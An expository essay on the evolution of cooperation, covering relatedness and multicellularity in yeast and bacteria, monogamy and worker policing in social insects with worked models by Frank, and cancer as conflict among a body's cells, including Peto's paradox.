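William Ratcliff's group has continued selecting snowflake yeast for large size. In 2023 it reported that after 600 daily rounds of selection, clusters growing without oxygen had become about 20,000 times larger, big enough to see with the naked eye, and were still clonal. *Metabolically driven flows enable exponential growth in macroscopic multicellular yeast* shows how the inner cells of such large clusters can avoid starving. The cells' metabolism changes the density of the liquid around them, which makes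 it flow and bring in nutrients, so a steady share of the cells keeps dividing as the cluster grows.

Cells of a clone can also differ without being in conflict. *Stochastic phenotypic switching arises in response to directional selection in experimentally evolved multicellular yeast* (Baselga-Cervera, Medina-Chávez and colleagues, 2025) reports signs that genetically identical cells from evolved multicellular strains switch at random between two states. Cells in both states carry the same genes, so selection within the cluster cannot act on this difference alone.

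Outsiders can still join a group founded by one cell. In another yeast, *Kluyveromyces lactis*, researchers selected for fast settling and obtained snowflake clusters, but also a single-celled strain that attaches to them. *Population density constrains coexistence of cooperative and cheating Kluyveromyces lactis* describes this strain as a cheat because it sinks with the clusters but grows faster than their cells. Checking relatedness in a group therefore requires finding out both how the group begins and what can join it later.

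Researchers took a different approach to cheats in an experiment with the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. In an unshaken vial, some mutants overproduce a sticky polymer, attach to one another and to the glass, and form a floating mat. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Evolution of multicellularity*, belonging to the mat has disadvantages for a cell, but the benefits outweigh them. Cells that stop making the polymer avoid the disadvantage of producing it and multiply within the mat, which eventually collapses. But these cheats can swim away, and mutation can turn their descendants back into mat-formers.

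*Life cycles, fitness decoupling and the evolution of multicellularity* (2014), by Katrin Hammerschmidt, Paul Rainey and colleagues, compared two ways for bacterial mats to reproduce. In one treatment, mats could reproduce only through cheats, which served as a primitive germ line, the cells that produce the next generation. In the other, the researchers removed cheats and mats produced new mats directly. In both, surviving lineages replaced those that failed to complete the cycle. In the treatment with cheats, mats became better at producing new mats while their cells became worse at growing, and a mechanism evolved for switching between the two cell types. Neither this divergence nor the switching mechanism evolved in the treatment without cheats.

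The decline in cell growth was only a short-term loss for the cells, because a lineage that leaves more mats also leaves more cells in the long run. The result still suggests that a part's tendency to leave the group can become useful to the whole if the whole's reproduction depends on it.

Such lineages also have to stay separate while they disperse. Rose, Hammerschmidt and colleagues tested this in a follow-up, *Meta-population structure and the evolutionary transition to multicellularity*. They kept some lineages apart throughout the cycle and let others compete as free cells between one mat and the next. Competition during dispersal favoured fast-growing cells at the expense of the groups.

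### Comparing species that stay together and species that gather

Experiments show what relatedness can do over hundreds or thousands of generations. *Group Formation, Relatedness, and the Evolution of Multicellularity* (Fisher, Cornwallis and West, 2013) compared 168 species to see whether it mattered over much longer periods. In 149 species, groups form when cells stay with their parent cell, so they are clonal. In the other 19, groups form when separate cells gather, so they may contain several clones.

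Fisher and colleagues mainly compared species that must form a multicellular body to complete their life cycle with species that do so only under some conditions. Multicellularity had become obligatory in nine of the 12 clonal lineages but in none of the five gathering lineages. If the nine obligatory cases were distributed at random among the 17 lineages, the chance that none would be in a gathering lineage would be just under 1%. The researchers' own test, which takes the species' family tree into account, gives even stronger evidence.

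Clonal species also had about six times as many cell types and were about twice as likely to have sterile cells. They had around 100 times as many cells per group and, among species with sterile cells, about three times the proportion of sterile cells, but neither difference was statistically significant. Relatedness also had no significant link to complex multicellularity, which has evolved only five times.

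The three clonal lineages that never became obligately multicellular show that clonality isn't sufficient. Relatedness also may not explain all of the difference. Nearly every clonal species passes through a single-cell stage, which gives its cells a shared development and might make specialised cell types easier to produce. Fisher and colleagues answer that this would affect which forms are possible, not which of them selection favours. That seems right, but the comparison still cannot separate the effect of relatedness from that of shared development.

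In species that form groups by gathering, group members can also be closely related. Fisher and colleagues cite a relatedness estimate of 0.98 for one slime mould. At that level, helping would need to be only 2% more productive than breeding. They suggest that exact equality matters because, with any shortfall, potential helpers may sometimes do better alone, so selection preserves their ability to live alone. This is plausible, but a 2% gap seems small to have that effect, and the slime moulds' long periods of feeding as single cells could preserve the same ability.

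### Mating in the ancestors of social insects

For insects, the corresponding prediction is that worker castes evolved in families with one father. E. O. Wilson had suggested instead that colonies arose because group living brought direct benefits, and that close kinship came later. In *Ancestral Monogamy Shows Kin Selection Is Key to the Evolution of Eusociality*, Hughes, Oldroyd and colleagues (2008) collected mating records for 267 species of social bees, wasps and ants and used the family tree to infer how their ancestors mated. The species covered eight of the nine separate origins of colony life in these insects. Females mated with a single male at all eight origins, and multiple mating always evolved later, although the statistical support for single mating ranged from very strong in one group of wasps to fairly weak in another (*P* = 0.043).

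The obvious weakness is the lack of a comparison with solitary species. Scientific American's *Monogamy and the Queen Bee* reports that Wilson raised this objection himself. *The evolution of non-reproductive workers in insect colonies with haplodiploid genetics* argues that if most ancestral species in the whole group mated singly, it is no surprise that the ancestors of the social ones did too. The same method would show that all eight of those ancestors had males with a single set of chromosomes, but nobody would take that as proof that this trait caused colony life. Hughes and colleagues concede that they cannot tell whether single mating came before colony life or evolved along with it.

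This objection applies less to their other test because it compares social species with one another. If daughters can still mate and breed, multiple mating by the mother should make helping less worthwhile and lead them to leave. Once workers have lost the ability to mate, it can no longer have this effect. Species in which mothers average more than two effective mates should therefore have workers that cannot mate, and Hughes and colleagues found no exceptions. Large colonies might favour both traits independently, so the pattern isn't conclusive, but Wilson's hypothesis gave no reason to expect it.

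Theorists have also disagreed about whether single mating promotes the evolution of sterile workers. One mathematical analysis found no consistent effect. Davies and Gardner (2018), in *Monogamy promotes altruistic sterility in insect societies*, noted that this analysis had considered only genes that make workers either fully sterile or not sterile at all. They extended it to genes with intermediate effects and a wider range of assumptions about colonies, and concluded that single mating does promote worker sterility.

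### Was there conflict at the start?

Jacobus Boomsma, who developed the monogamy hypothesis, argued in a 2022 book that conflict played very little part in the origin of bodies and insect colonies, because in both cases relatedness to siblings equals relatedness to offspring, so there was no conflict to resolve. The transition, on his account, occurs when helpers become permanently committed to helping, and only in closed groups, which no outside genes enter after the founding. Later conflicts, such as those over worker-laid eggs, changed the details of colonies that already existed.

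Bourke agrees that the first multicellular bodies had no conflict among their cells, because they were small clones with few cell divisions and therefore almost no mutations. But he points out that earlier transitions had already dealt with other conflicts. Genomes had gained some control over DNA that copies itself to new places in the genome, and over genes that bias their own transmission. Offspring inherited mitochondria from only one parent, which limited conflict between mitochondria and the nucleus. Without these controls, genetically identical cells could still have contained genes with conflicting interests.

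Bourke's disagreement goes further for insect colonies. He separates three decisions that a daughter in the earliest families might have faced. The relatednesses below assume a single pair of parents mated for life and two sets of chromosomes in both sexes, as in termites.

| Decision | If she breeds | If she does not | Effect on the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave to breed, or stay and help | 0.5 to offspring | 0.5 to siblings | Workers agree about helping |
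| Develop as a future queen, or as a worker | 0.5 to offspring | 0.25 to a sibling's offspring | Adults are equally related to all the larvae, so they have no reason to favour her |
| Replace the queen, or leave her in place | 0.5 to offspring | 0.5 to siblings | The queen gets grandoffspring (0.25) in place of offspring (0.5), and other workers get nieces and nephews (0.25) in place of siblings (0.5) |

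In a clone, every figure in the table would be 1. Families therefore match clones only on the decision about helping, which Boomsma's argument relies on. Bourke thinks that conflict over how larvae develop often had little effect, because the queen or the adult workers could control which larvae became queens. Conflict over replacing the queen was more serious. While the queen is healthy, a daughter gains nothing on average by raising offspring instead of siblings, but if the queen dies or stops laying, there are no more siblings to raise.

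The first colonies were probably small, and a worker in a small colony has few rivals for the queen's place and a fair chance of outliving her. Selection should have favoured workers that kept the ability to mate, which would have delayed the evolution of a permanent worker caste. As colonies grow, more workers compete for the same place and each one's chances fall. *Colony Size Evolution and the Origin of Eusociality in Corbiculate Bees* also makes this point. Bodies didn't have this problem, because their reproductive cells are a lineage and don't depend on one individual's survival.

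Boomsma would answer that a daughter can replace the queen only by mating with an outsider, which cannot happen in a closed group. Bourke doubts that the ancestral groups were closed. In many solitary bees and wasps, females mate with outside males while still at the nest, and it is hard to see what would have stopped the first helpers from doing the same. Bumblebee workers still have the organ that stores sperm, as do the workers of hornets and their relatives, which suggests that workers lost their reproductive abilities gradually. Groups may have become closed because workers lost the ability to mate, rather than the other way round.

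A model by Rees-Baylis and colleagues (2024) suggested that mothers who underfeed some daughters could turn them into helpers even when the mothers mate with several males. Boomsma (2025) replied in *Maternal manipulation in the social Hymenoptera* that monogamy is a condition only for permanent castes fixed before adulthood. He sees societies whose helpers can still become breeders as a separate line of evolution, and says there is no evidence that any of them in ants, bees or wasps developed into colonies with permanent castes.

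Part of this dispute is about when the transition begins. If it begins only when workers can no longer mate, conflict over replacing the queen comes before it, and Boomsma's conclusion follows largely from the definition. Another part is factual, namely whether the ancestors of ants and honeybees went through a stage in which daughters could take over the nest. Living species give only indirect evidence about this. Bourke has the stronger argument about relatedness, because equal relatedness to siblings and offspring determines only whether to help.

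## Checking whether competition among parts is policed

When relatives still have conflicting interests over who reproduces, the next step is to check for policing. A group with no policing gives a baseline for judging what policing adds.

### A group without policing

Selfishness in Frank's simple model of competing neighbours settles at 1 − *r*. Frank (1996), in *Policing and group cohesion when resources vary*, sets out the model step by step. Let *z* be an individual's selfishness and *Z* the average selfishness in its group. The individual's fitness is

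*w* = (*z*/*Z*)(1 − *Z*).

The first factor is the individual's share of the group's output, relative to an average member's share. The second is the group's output as a fraction of the maximum.

Multiplying out gives *w* = *z*/*Z* − *z*. If an individual becomes slightly more selfish, the group average rises too, because the group contains the individual and perhaps relatives with the same gene. Relatedness in this model is the rate at which *Z* rises with *z*. Taking the derivative with this in mind, and setting it to zero where everyone is equally selfish, gives

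(1 − *r*)/*z* − 1 = 0,

so *z* = 1 − *r*. Output is then 1 − *z* = *r*, so a group with *r* = 0.25 produces a quarter of what it could.

A group of four strangers has this relatedness, since each member makes up a quarter of the group. Their selfishness settles at 0.75, and each has a fitness of 0.25. If all four cut their selfishness to 0.1, each would have a fitness of 0.9. But if one of them then went back to 0.75, its fitness would rise to about 2.1 and the others' would fall to 0.28. Once all four are at 0.75, no one gains by changing alone. For example, moving to either 0.5 or 1 would lower an individual's fitness to about 0.23.

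### Adding policing

Frank (1995), in *Mutual policing and repression of competition in the evolution of cooperative groups*, added a second trait to this model, the amount *a* that an individual invests in repressing competition among all members of its group. With *A* for the group's average investment and *c* for the cost per unit, fitness becomes

*w* = [*A* − *ca* + (1 − *A*)*z*/*Z*] × [1 − (1 − *A*)*Z*].

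A fraction *A* of the group's interactions is now controlled, and members share the proceeds from that fraction equally. They compete over the rest as before, and only this competition reduces the group's output.

Suppose that nobody polices, so that selfishness is 1 − *r* and everyone's fitness is *r*. A rare mutant then invests a small amount *a*. The average investment in its group is *ra*, because relatives tend to share the mutation. Everyone is equally selfish, so the first bracket is 1 − *ca*. The second is 1 − (1 − *ra*)(1 − *r*), which equals *r*[1 + *a*(1 − *r*)]. The mutant's fitness is therefore

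*w* = *r*(1 − *ca*)[1 + *a*(1 − *r*)].

For small *a*, this is greater than *r* if

*c* < 1 − *r*.

Policing that reduces an individual's own fitness can therefore spread more easily when relatedness is low. This is surprising, because high relatedness returns more of the benefit of policing to the individual's own genes. But when relatedness is high, the group is already doing well, so the individual has more to lose by policing. These two effects cancel in the formula, leaving 1 − *r*, the amount of selfishness to repress.

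In a group of four strangers, an individual that invests 0.1 in policing, at a cost of 0.2 per unit, raises its own fitness from 0.250 to 0.263. The other three, which do no policing, reach 0.269. Policing is thus a form of cooperation, because individuals that police do worse than the rest of their group but better than members of groups without police. With *r* = 0.9, the same investment would instead lower the individual's fitness from 0.900 to 0.891.

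The result depends on how much damage competition does. In Frank's model, a group produces nothing if everyone competes at an intensity of 1, so groups of strangers produce almost nothing before policing appears. If full competition instead reduced a group's output by only a tenth, and intensity could not go above 1, both strangers and siblings would compete at full intensity, output would be 0.9, and the same calculation would give the condition *c* < *r*/9. The limit on *c* would be less than 0.006 per unit for twenty strangers, and ten times as high for a group with *r* = 0.5. So low relatedness seems to favour policing only if competition would otherwise do great harm.

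Frank also found that small differences in members' resources can produce large differences in how much they police. If half the members have 7.5% more resources than average and half have 7.5% less, and each unit of policing uses 0.1 units of resources, the richer half invest twice the average amount in policing and the poorer half invest nothing. A group may therefore have effective policing even though most of its members do none.

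### Worker policing in the honeybee

Frank (2003), in *Repression of competition and the evolution of cooperation*, distinguishes policing that directly raises a group's output from policing that shifts reproduction from one class of members to another. Honeybee workers shift reproduction from workers to the queen by eating eggs that other workers have laid, so more of the colony's males are her sons.

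Whether this benefits the workers that do it depends on how many males the queen has mated with. If she has mated with *n* males who fathered equal numbers of workers, the average relatedness between workers is 1/4 + 1/(2*n*). A worker's average relatedness to another worker's son is half of that, or 1/8 + 1/(4*n*).

| Queen's mates | Worker's *r* to her own son | *r* to a queen's son | *r* to another worker's son | Queen's sons that a worker's son must displace for policing to pay |
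|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 | more than 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | more than 1 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.15 | more than 0.6 |

The last column follows from a condition in Frank's 2003 article. Selection favours policing if the number of queen's sons that each worker's son displaces, multiplied by a worker's relatedness to the queen's sons, is greater than her relatedness to another worker's son. If each worker's son displaces one of the queen's, this condition is met once the queen has more than two mates. But a worker is twice as closely related to her own sons as to the queen's, however many mates the queen has. In a colony whose queen has mated ten times, selection therefore favours workers that lay eggs themselves and eat other workers' eggs.

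Ratnieks and Visscher tested the prediction about policing in 1989. They chose honeybees because queens mate with 10 to 20 males. In 24 trials, they placed worker-laid and queen-laid eggs in colonies. A day later, 9 of 1,340 worker-laid eggs remained (0.7%), compared with 661 of 1,461 queen-laid eggs (45%).

Policing would be very wasteful if workers also removed more than half the queen's eggs in undisturbed hives. *Killing and replacing queen-laid eggs* points out that earlier experimenters had moved the eggs with forceps, mostly into unrelated colonies. When researchers left the queen's eggs where she had laid them, workers wrongly removed only 9.6% of those in male cells and 4.1% of those in worker cells over two days. The queen replaced most of these within three days, so fewer than 2% of the cells were left without a new egg.

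Workers may instead remove these eggs because many are dead or defective. Workers do clear out dead brood, and some studies, though not all, have found that worker-laid eggs hatch less often than queen-laid ones. Ratnieks and Wenseleers (2008), in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond*, reject this explanation because honeybee workers do not remove dead eggs laid by the queen, and because colonies that have lost their queen typically rear a large batch of workers' sons. Worker-laid eggs would also need extremely poor viability to explain why nearly all of them are removed.

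### Policing when the queen has mated once

The relatedness explanation has more trouble with species whose workers police even though their queens mate only once, such as the European hornet *Vespa crabro*. Hornet workers are more closely related to one another's sons than to the queen's, but they remove one another's eggs about as thoroughly as honeybees do. Hammond and Keller compared 50 species of ants, bees and wasps in *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* (2004) and found no apparent effect of relatedness on which females produced the males. They also criticised the standard comparison between honeybees and stingless bees, whose queens mate once. In most of the stingless bee species the queen produces all the males, although biologists had assumed that workers generally produce males.

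The main alternative to the relatedness explanation is that worker reproduction makes the colony less efficient, for example because workers that lay eggs do less work. The calculation with relatedness can include this loss. When the queen has mated once, selection still favors policing if the colony loses more than 1.5 of the queen's sons, or an equivalent number of other offspring, for each worker's son it raises. When she has mated several times, a smaller loss is enough, so relatedness and efficiency can both matter.

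Later evidence is hard to reconcile with the claim that relatedness has no effect on the share of males that are workers' sons. Ratnieks and Wenseleers report that in an analysis of 90 species, workers' sons made up an average of 0.14% of adult males in species where workers were more closely related to the queen's sons, and 14% in species where they were more closely related to other workers' sons. But Ratnieks and Wenseleers agree that much of the variation remains unexplained, including why many species whose queens mate only once have almost no workers' sons.

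Policing can also change while relatedness stays the same. *Mechanisms of social regulation change across colony development in an ant* describes tests on 15 colonies of the ant *Camponotus floridanus*, each founded by one queen. The researchers gave eggs to groups of twenty workers when the colonies had 60 to 80 members, then again at 200 to 300 and at more than 1,000. Workers policed only once their colony had grown, so relatedness alone cannot determine when policing happens.

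Some policing workers also benefit more directly, because they lay eggs themselves and removing a rival's egg helps their own sons. Evidence that parts remove one another's offspring therefore doesn't establish that they do so for the benefit of the whole, even if the whole benefits.

### Does policing reduce the number of competitors?

Removing workers' eggs limits how many of their sons survive. Over many generations it can also reduce how many workers lay, because laying has drawbacks and no longer brings much benefit. Wenseleers, Hart and Ratnieks (2004) argued that this explains why very few workers in many species try to reproduce.

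Ratnieks and Wenseleers calculated how many workers should lay if nobody policed. A worker that lays gains a chance to replace other males with her own sons, but the colony loses her work. As more workers lay, each one gains a smaller share of the males and the loss of another helper becomes more serious. In a large colony, the two effects balance when the share of workers that lay is

(1 − *r*)/(1 + *r*),

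where *r* is the average relatedness between workers. This gives 14% if the queen has mated once, 33% if she has mated twice and 54% if she has mated ten times. The calculation assumes that laying workers do no other work. It does not predict that everyone will lay, even in a honeybee colony, but it predicts far more than the actual figure of less than one in a thousand.

Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006) compared policing with worker laying in nine wasp species and the honeybee. They measured policing by how much less likely worker-laid eggs were to survive than queen-laid eggs, and dissected workers to see which had nearly mature eggs in their ovaries. The table shows five of the ten species.

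| Species | *r* between workers | Effectiveness of policing | Laying workers, queen present | Laying workers, queen absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee | 0.30 | 98.4% | 0.07% | 36% |
| Common wasp (*Vespula vulgaris*) | 0.51 | 100% | 1.0% | 30% |
| European hornet | 0.68 | 98.0% | 2.8% | 12% |
| Norwegian wasp (*Dolichovespula norwegica*) | 0.71 | 94.1% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Paper wasp (*Polistes chinensis*) | 0.75 | 41.4% | 32% | 26% |

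The more effective the policing, the fewer workers laid eggs (correlation −0.94). This pattern holds even without the paper wasp, which is an extreme case. Fewer than 3% of workers laid eggs in the four species with policing at least 98% effective, compared with between 5.7% and 11.9% in the five other wasps.

In colonies with a queen, more workers laid eggs in species with higher relatedness (correlation 0.82), the opposite of what voluntary restraint would predict. This was apparently because policing was also less effective in those species. In colonies without a queen, where policing stops, fewer workers laid eggs when relatedness was high (correlation −0.79). Kinship therefore seems to encourage restraint, but policing hides this effect in colonies with a queen.

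The comparison between colonies with and without a queen does not isolate the effect of policing, because losing the queen also removes her chemical signals and the prospect of more sisters to raise. Both could affect whether workers lay. In some species, the expected difference is also missing. Norwegian wasp workers laid at the same rate with and without a queen, although policing removed most of their eggs. The same was true of the Saxon wasp *Dolichovespula saxonica*, where the rate was about 12%. The data strongly support a deterrent effect in honeybees and common wasps, but not in every species that polices.

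Competition can also be important even when the rate of egg removal is high. Saxon wasp workers laid about 81% of the male eggs in the colonies studied. Their eggs were only about an eighth as likely as the queen's to become adults, but 35% of adult males were still workers' sons. Honeybee workers lay 7% of male eggs, and about 0.1% of adult males are their sons. To judge whether policing works, one needs to know both how many parts try to compete and how many succeed.

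### Removing the motive and removing the payoff

A whole can be free of visible competition either because its parts have nothing to gain from competing or because policing suppresses it. Competing would bring the cells of a clone no benefit that selection could act on. In a honeybee colony, each worker would still gain if her own sons survived. Policing removes most of that benefit, but selection continues to favour any worker that can evade policing.

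Ratnieks and Wenseleers give several examples of workers that do:

- Workers of two Asian honeybees, *Apis florea* and *Apis cerana*, lay in unrelated colonies that have lost their queen and stopped policing.
- Bumblebee workers sometimes kill their mother, who would otherwise eat their eggs.
- In the stingless bee *Schwarziana quadripunctata*, some larvae in worker-sized cells develop into miniature queens. These make up 86% of the queens reared but only 22% of those that head colonies.

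In anarchistic honeybee colonies, workers lay eggs that survive policing even though a queen is present, possibly because the eggs chemically resemble hers. Cape honeybee workers also lay eggs that survive policing, but in other bees' colonies. *Effects of Selection for Honey Bee Worker Reproduction on Foraging Traits* concerns a line of honeybees bred for high rates of worker reproduction. Selection could produce such a line only if bees differ genetically in how readily they reproduce as workers, so a lack of heritable variation does not explain why successful laying is rare in ordinary hives.

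Policing can even increase investment in competition. In Frank's 1996 model, if selfishness costs the individual nothing and policing approaches complete control, selfishness rises towards

(1 − *r*)/[*r*(1 − *c*)].

With *r* = 0.25 and *c* = 0.2, this is 3.75, or five times the level without policing. Policing keeps most of this selfishness from having any effect, but the selfishness would be ruinous if policing disappeared. Frank compares it to the high internal pressure of a deep-sea fish, which explodes when brought to the surface. If selfishness itself reduces a part's fitness, it may rise at first but tends to fall once policing is strong, because most of the effort put into it is wasted. Effective policing can therefore maintain harmony whether the parts' underlying competitiveness has risen or fallen.

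A third possibility is to remove the means of competing, as adult bees do when they control which larvae become queens. Ratnieks and Wenseleers calculate that about 56% of honeybee larvae would become queens if they could choose. Only about 0.01% do, because adult workers build few queen cells and give the other larvae too little food to become queens. In *Melipona* stingless bees, queens are the same size as workers and develop in identical sealed cells, so workers can't use food or cell size to control which larvae become queens. Up to 20% of females become queens, the share predicted if larvae choose freely and their mother has mated once.

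*Melipona* workers kill the surplus queens soon after they emerge, but this has not eliminated the surplus. Presumably a larva still gains on average from becoming a queen, since a few queens succeed. Punishment after the attempt deters only if it lowers the expected benefit enough, and by then the colony has already lost a potential worker.

Removing the policing changes nothing if the parts would gain nothing by competing without it. If only the policing keeps them from gaining, competition may return as soon as policing fails, as it does in honeybee colonies that lose their queen. Telling these cases apart directly requires disabling the policing and leaving everything else unchanged.

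### Is enforcement central to cooperation?

Ågren, Davies and Foster argued in a 2019 review, *Enforcement is central to the evolution of cooperation*, that mechanisms suppressing selfish behaviour are a common and often critical part of cooperation at every level of life. Their examples include the control of selfish DNA, the inheritance of mitochondria from one parent, policing in insects, punishment in humans, and the choice of cooperative partners in mutualisms, which are partnerships that benefit both species.

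The claim that competition among parts is policed is easier to support when "enforcement" covers different kinds of mechanism. Inheritance from one parent keeps different lineages of mitochondria apart, so it partly removes the conflict of interest that leads them to compete, whereas eating a worker's egg removes only the benefit of laying it. Calling both enforcement is reasonable when asking whether wholes have ways to limit conflict, but less helpful for predicting what will happen when one of those ways fails.

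The claim is most convincing for unrelated partners, because kinship can't restrain them. Soybean plants cut off resources to root nodules whose bacteria fail to supply nitrogen. Reef fish chase cleaner fish that bite them instead of eating their parasites, and Ratnieks and Wenseleers report that the cleaners cooperate better afterwards. In both cases, the partner that enforces cooperation benefits directly, so enforcement can evolve even when the partners are unrelated. Enforcement in human groups may work similarly. A comparison of 15 small-scale societies found more cooperation where people punished uncooperative members more.

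For related parts, enforcement seems to matter more for how far cooperation goes than for whether it begins. The first multicellular clones had no conflict among their cells to police. In insect families, Ratnieks and Wenseleers found little evidence that coercion played a significant role in the origin of colonies. Mothers and siblings both benefit from making a daughter help, and she has no reason to resist if she can raise full siblings as productively as her own offspring. Ratnieks and Wenseleers argue that colony life should have evolved more often if coercion had been enough to start it.

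Their own calculation also suggests that insect societies would survive without enforcement. About 86% of workers would still refrain from laying in a colony whose queen had mated once, and 46% would in a honeybee colony. Policing accounts for most of the difference between that 46% and the nearly complete restraint of real honeybees. Bourke accordingly treats worker policing as stabilizing existing groups, and thinks this stability allowed some colonies to evolve larger differences between queens and workers. This is consistent with Frank's 1995 claim that self-restraint through kinship is not enough for social complexity to increase, because that claim is about what happens after groups form.

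The parts that police others have interests too, so their policing also needs an explanation. Honeybee workers remove one another's eggs mainly because they are more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons. If the queen had mated only once and workers' sons did the colony no extra harm, selection would favour leaving the eggs alone.

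## Checking for new conflict during the whole's lifetime

When a body develops from a single cell, its cells' interests are identical only at the start. Each cell division can introduce a mutation, and if the mutation makes the cell divide faster or survive longer, its descendants can gradually replace their neighbours. Cancer is the most familiar result. Bourke explains that a tumour's interests conflict with its body's because the body's eggs and sperm do not carry the new mutations behind the tumour, so the body's reproduction does not spread them. Selection among cells therefore favours the tumour's growth even if the body leaves no offspring. *Principles of cooperation across systems* lists five ways cancer cells cheat. They divide without limit, fail to die when they should, stop doing specialised work, take more than their share of resources and damage their surroundings.

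Selection among bodies opposes tumours only to the extent that they reduce the number of surviving offspring. Suppose a cancer kills one animal in ten, and a defence would prevent these deaths but reduce every animal's offspring by 1%. If the cancer kills before the animals breed, the population loses 10% of its offspring, so selection favours the defence. If it kills just as many animals after they have produced 95% of their offspring, and the young need no further care, the loss is only 0.5%, so selection favours animals without the defence.

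### Losing one control after another

A cell usually has to escape several controls before it becomes cancerous. *Towards a more robust comparative oncology* (Dujon, Biro and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates of one to ten cancer-causing mutations per tumour in humans and about four in dogs.

In a simplified example, a body goes through 10¹³ cell divisions, and each division has a 10⁻⁷ chance of disabling a given control, so about a million cells lose that control. The chance of losing two given controls in the same division is only 10⁻¹⁴, which gives an average of one such cell for every ten bodies.

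However, a cell can lose the controls one at a time. If a cell that has lost one control grows into a clone of 10⁸ cells, about ten of the roughly 10⁸ divisions will disable the second control. The clone will therefore contain about ten double mutants, or more if some of these have already divided.

By the same calculation, if every mutant clone grows to *M* cells, each further loss of a control multiplies the number of clones by *M* × 10⁻⁷. The table assumes that cells lose the controls in a fixed order.

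| Growth between losses | Clones that have lost one control | Two controls | Three controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (all lost at once) | 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 0.00000001 |
| To 1,000 cells | 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.01 |
| To 100,000 cells | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 100 |

An extra control is very valuable while mutant clones stay small, but it adds almost nothing once they reach ten million cells, because each clone by then produces an average of one new clone that also escapes the extra control. Keeping clones small can therefore matter more than having many controls.

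A mutation early in development can also end up in a large clone even if it gives the cells no advantage. If one cell loses a control when the embryo has 1,000 cells, about a thousandth of the adult's cells will lack it. Compton, Harris and colleagues (2023) call these "jackpot" mutations in *Cancer Prevalence Across Vertebrates*. The numbers here are only illustrative, since the chance of a mutation per division is hard to measure.

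### The body's controls

Early in development, many animals set aside the cells that will produce eggs or sperm. Mutations in other cells then cannot reach the next generation, so any advantage a tumour's cells gain ends with the body's death. But this does not prevent tumours, because selection among cells does not depend on what happens after the body dies.

Bourke describes a hypothesis by Reeve and Jeanne about why this early separation evolved. Suppose each ordinary cell lineage acquires ten mutations while one protected lineage acquires two. Two ordinary lineages then differ by twenty mutations, but each differs from the protected one by only twelve. If an ordinary lineage isn't going to produce the eggs and sperm itself, it therefore does best when the protected lineage produces them.

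Other controls limit how many times cells can divide. Chromosomes have protective ends that shorten with each division unless the enzyme telomerase rebuilds them. Dujon and colleagues report that rodent species weighing over 10 kg repress telomerase in their body cells, so those cells eventually stop dividing. In the example above, a mutant with twenty divisions left could produce about a million cells, which would contain 0.1 double mutants on average. With forty divisions left, it could produce about 10¹² cells, and the limit would provide little protection. A mutation that switches telomerase back on removes the limit.

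A cell with damaged DNA may also stop dividing while it repairs the damage, or kill itself. Elephants have about 20 copies of *TP53*, a gene involved in these responses, so a mutation that disables one copy leaves the others working. To test whether species with stronger responses get less cancer, Compton and colleagues exposed cells from 15 species to radiation and a chemotherapy drug. They found no statistically significant relationship, though 15 species may be too few to reveal one.

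The structure of a tissue can confine mutants that survive these controls. The lining of the colon, for example, consists of many small pits, each renewed by a few stem cells. Most other cells in a pit last only days, so their mutations disappear with them. A mutant stem cell usually spreads no further than its own pit. Naked mole rat cells also stop dividing unusually quickly when they touch their neighbours.

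The immune system can kill cells that have escaped the other controls, but it has to distinguish them from the healthy cells they came from. Dujon and colleagues mention that bats have particularly strong immune defences. They also stress that defences against cancer use energy and interfere with other functions, which helps explain why selection has not eliminated cancer.

### Body size, lifespan and cancer

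In 1977 Richard Peto observed that larger and longer-lived species did not seem to get more cancer than others. This became known as Peto's paradox because, if every cell had the same chance of becoming cancerous, an animal with a thousand times as many cells would have roughly a thousand times the risk. Within our own species, taller people do get more cancer than shorter ones, as Lynch (2025) notes in *Peto's paradox revisited (revisited, revisited, revisited, and revisited yet again)*. But early comparisons between species supported Peto, including *Lifetime cancer prevalence and life history traits in mammals*, which found no link between cancer and either body mass or lifespan in 29 species.

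Larger data sets have since challenged this. Compton and colleagues collected 16,049 post-mortem records from zoos, aquariums and similar institutions, covering 292 species of amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals. The share of animals with any tumour, benign or malignant, rose by 2.1 percentage points for each tenfold increase in body mass. The share with a malignant tumour rose by only 0.65 points, which was not statistically significant. In the 2025 journal version of *Cancer Prevalence across Vertebrates*, body mass was linked to malignancy only after controlling for the length of pregnancy. Species with longer pregnancies had less cancer, perhaps because they invest more in controlling how cells multiply.

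In *No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates*, Butler, Baker and colleagues (2025) reanalysed published records for 263 species. They modelled the number of malignant tumours in each species instead of the percentage, and found that larger species had significantly more. This held both among birds and mammals and among amphibians and reptiles.

These studies are good evidence that size makes some difference, but the difference is small. An elephant of 4,800 kg weighs 240,000 times as much as a 20-gram mouse. Compton and colleagues found that, with length of pregnancy held constant, the share of animals with malignant tumours rises by 0.68 percentage points for each tenfold increase in weight. At that rate, the share would be less than 4 points higher in elephants than in mice. The average for mammals is about 10%. Large animals must therefore have much less cancer per cell.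 Whether this still counts as Peto's paradox depends on the definition. Butler and colleagues treat the paradox as the claim that size and cancer are unrelated, whereas Dujon and colleagues focus more on how far actual cancer rates fall below those expected from the number of cells.

Butler and colleagues also found that birds and mammals whose ancestors changed size rapidly have less cancer than others of the same size. In the Asian elephant, this history is associated with a 56% lower predicted rate of malignancy. They infer that better defences against cancer evolved along with large bodies. This is plausible, but they did not measure the defences.

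Dujon and colleagues reanalysed seven data sets. Larger mammals had slightly more malignant tumours in Compton and colleagues' data, but in separate data on causes of death they were slightly less likely to die of cancer. Selection among bodies could produce this pattern, since it acts on the harm tumours do and not on their number. But large animals may also die of cancer less often because zoos take better care of them, or because a tumour has to grow larger to kill them. The trends also depended on how many animals of each species had been examined. When Dujon and colleagues shuffled these sample sizes among species, the trend in malignancy remained significant in 42 of 50 simulations, and the trend in deaths in 45 or 30, depending on how they measured deaths. They consider the paradox unresolved.

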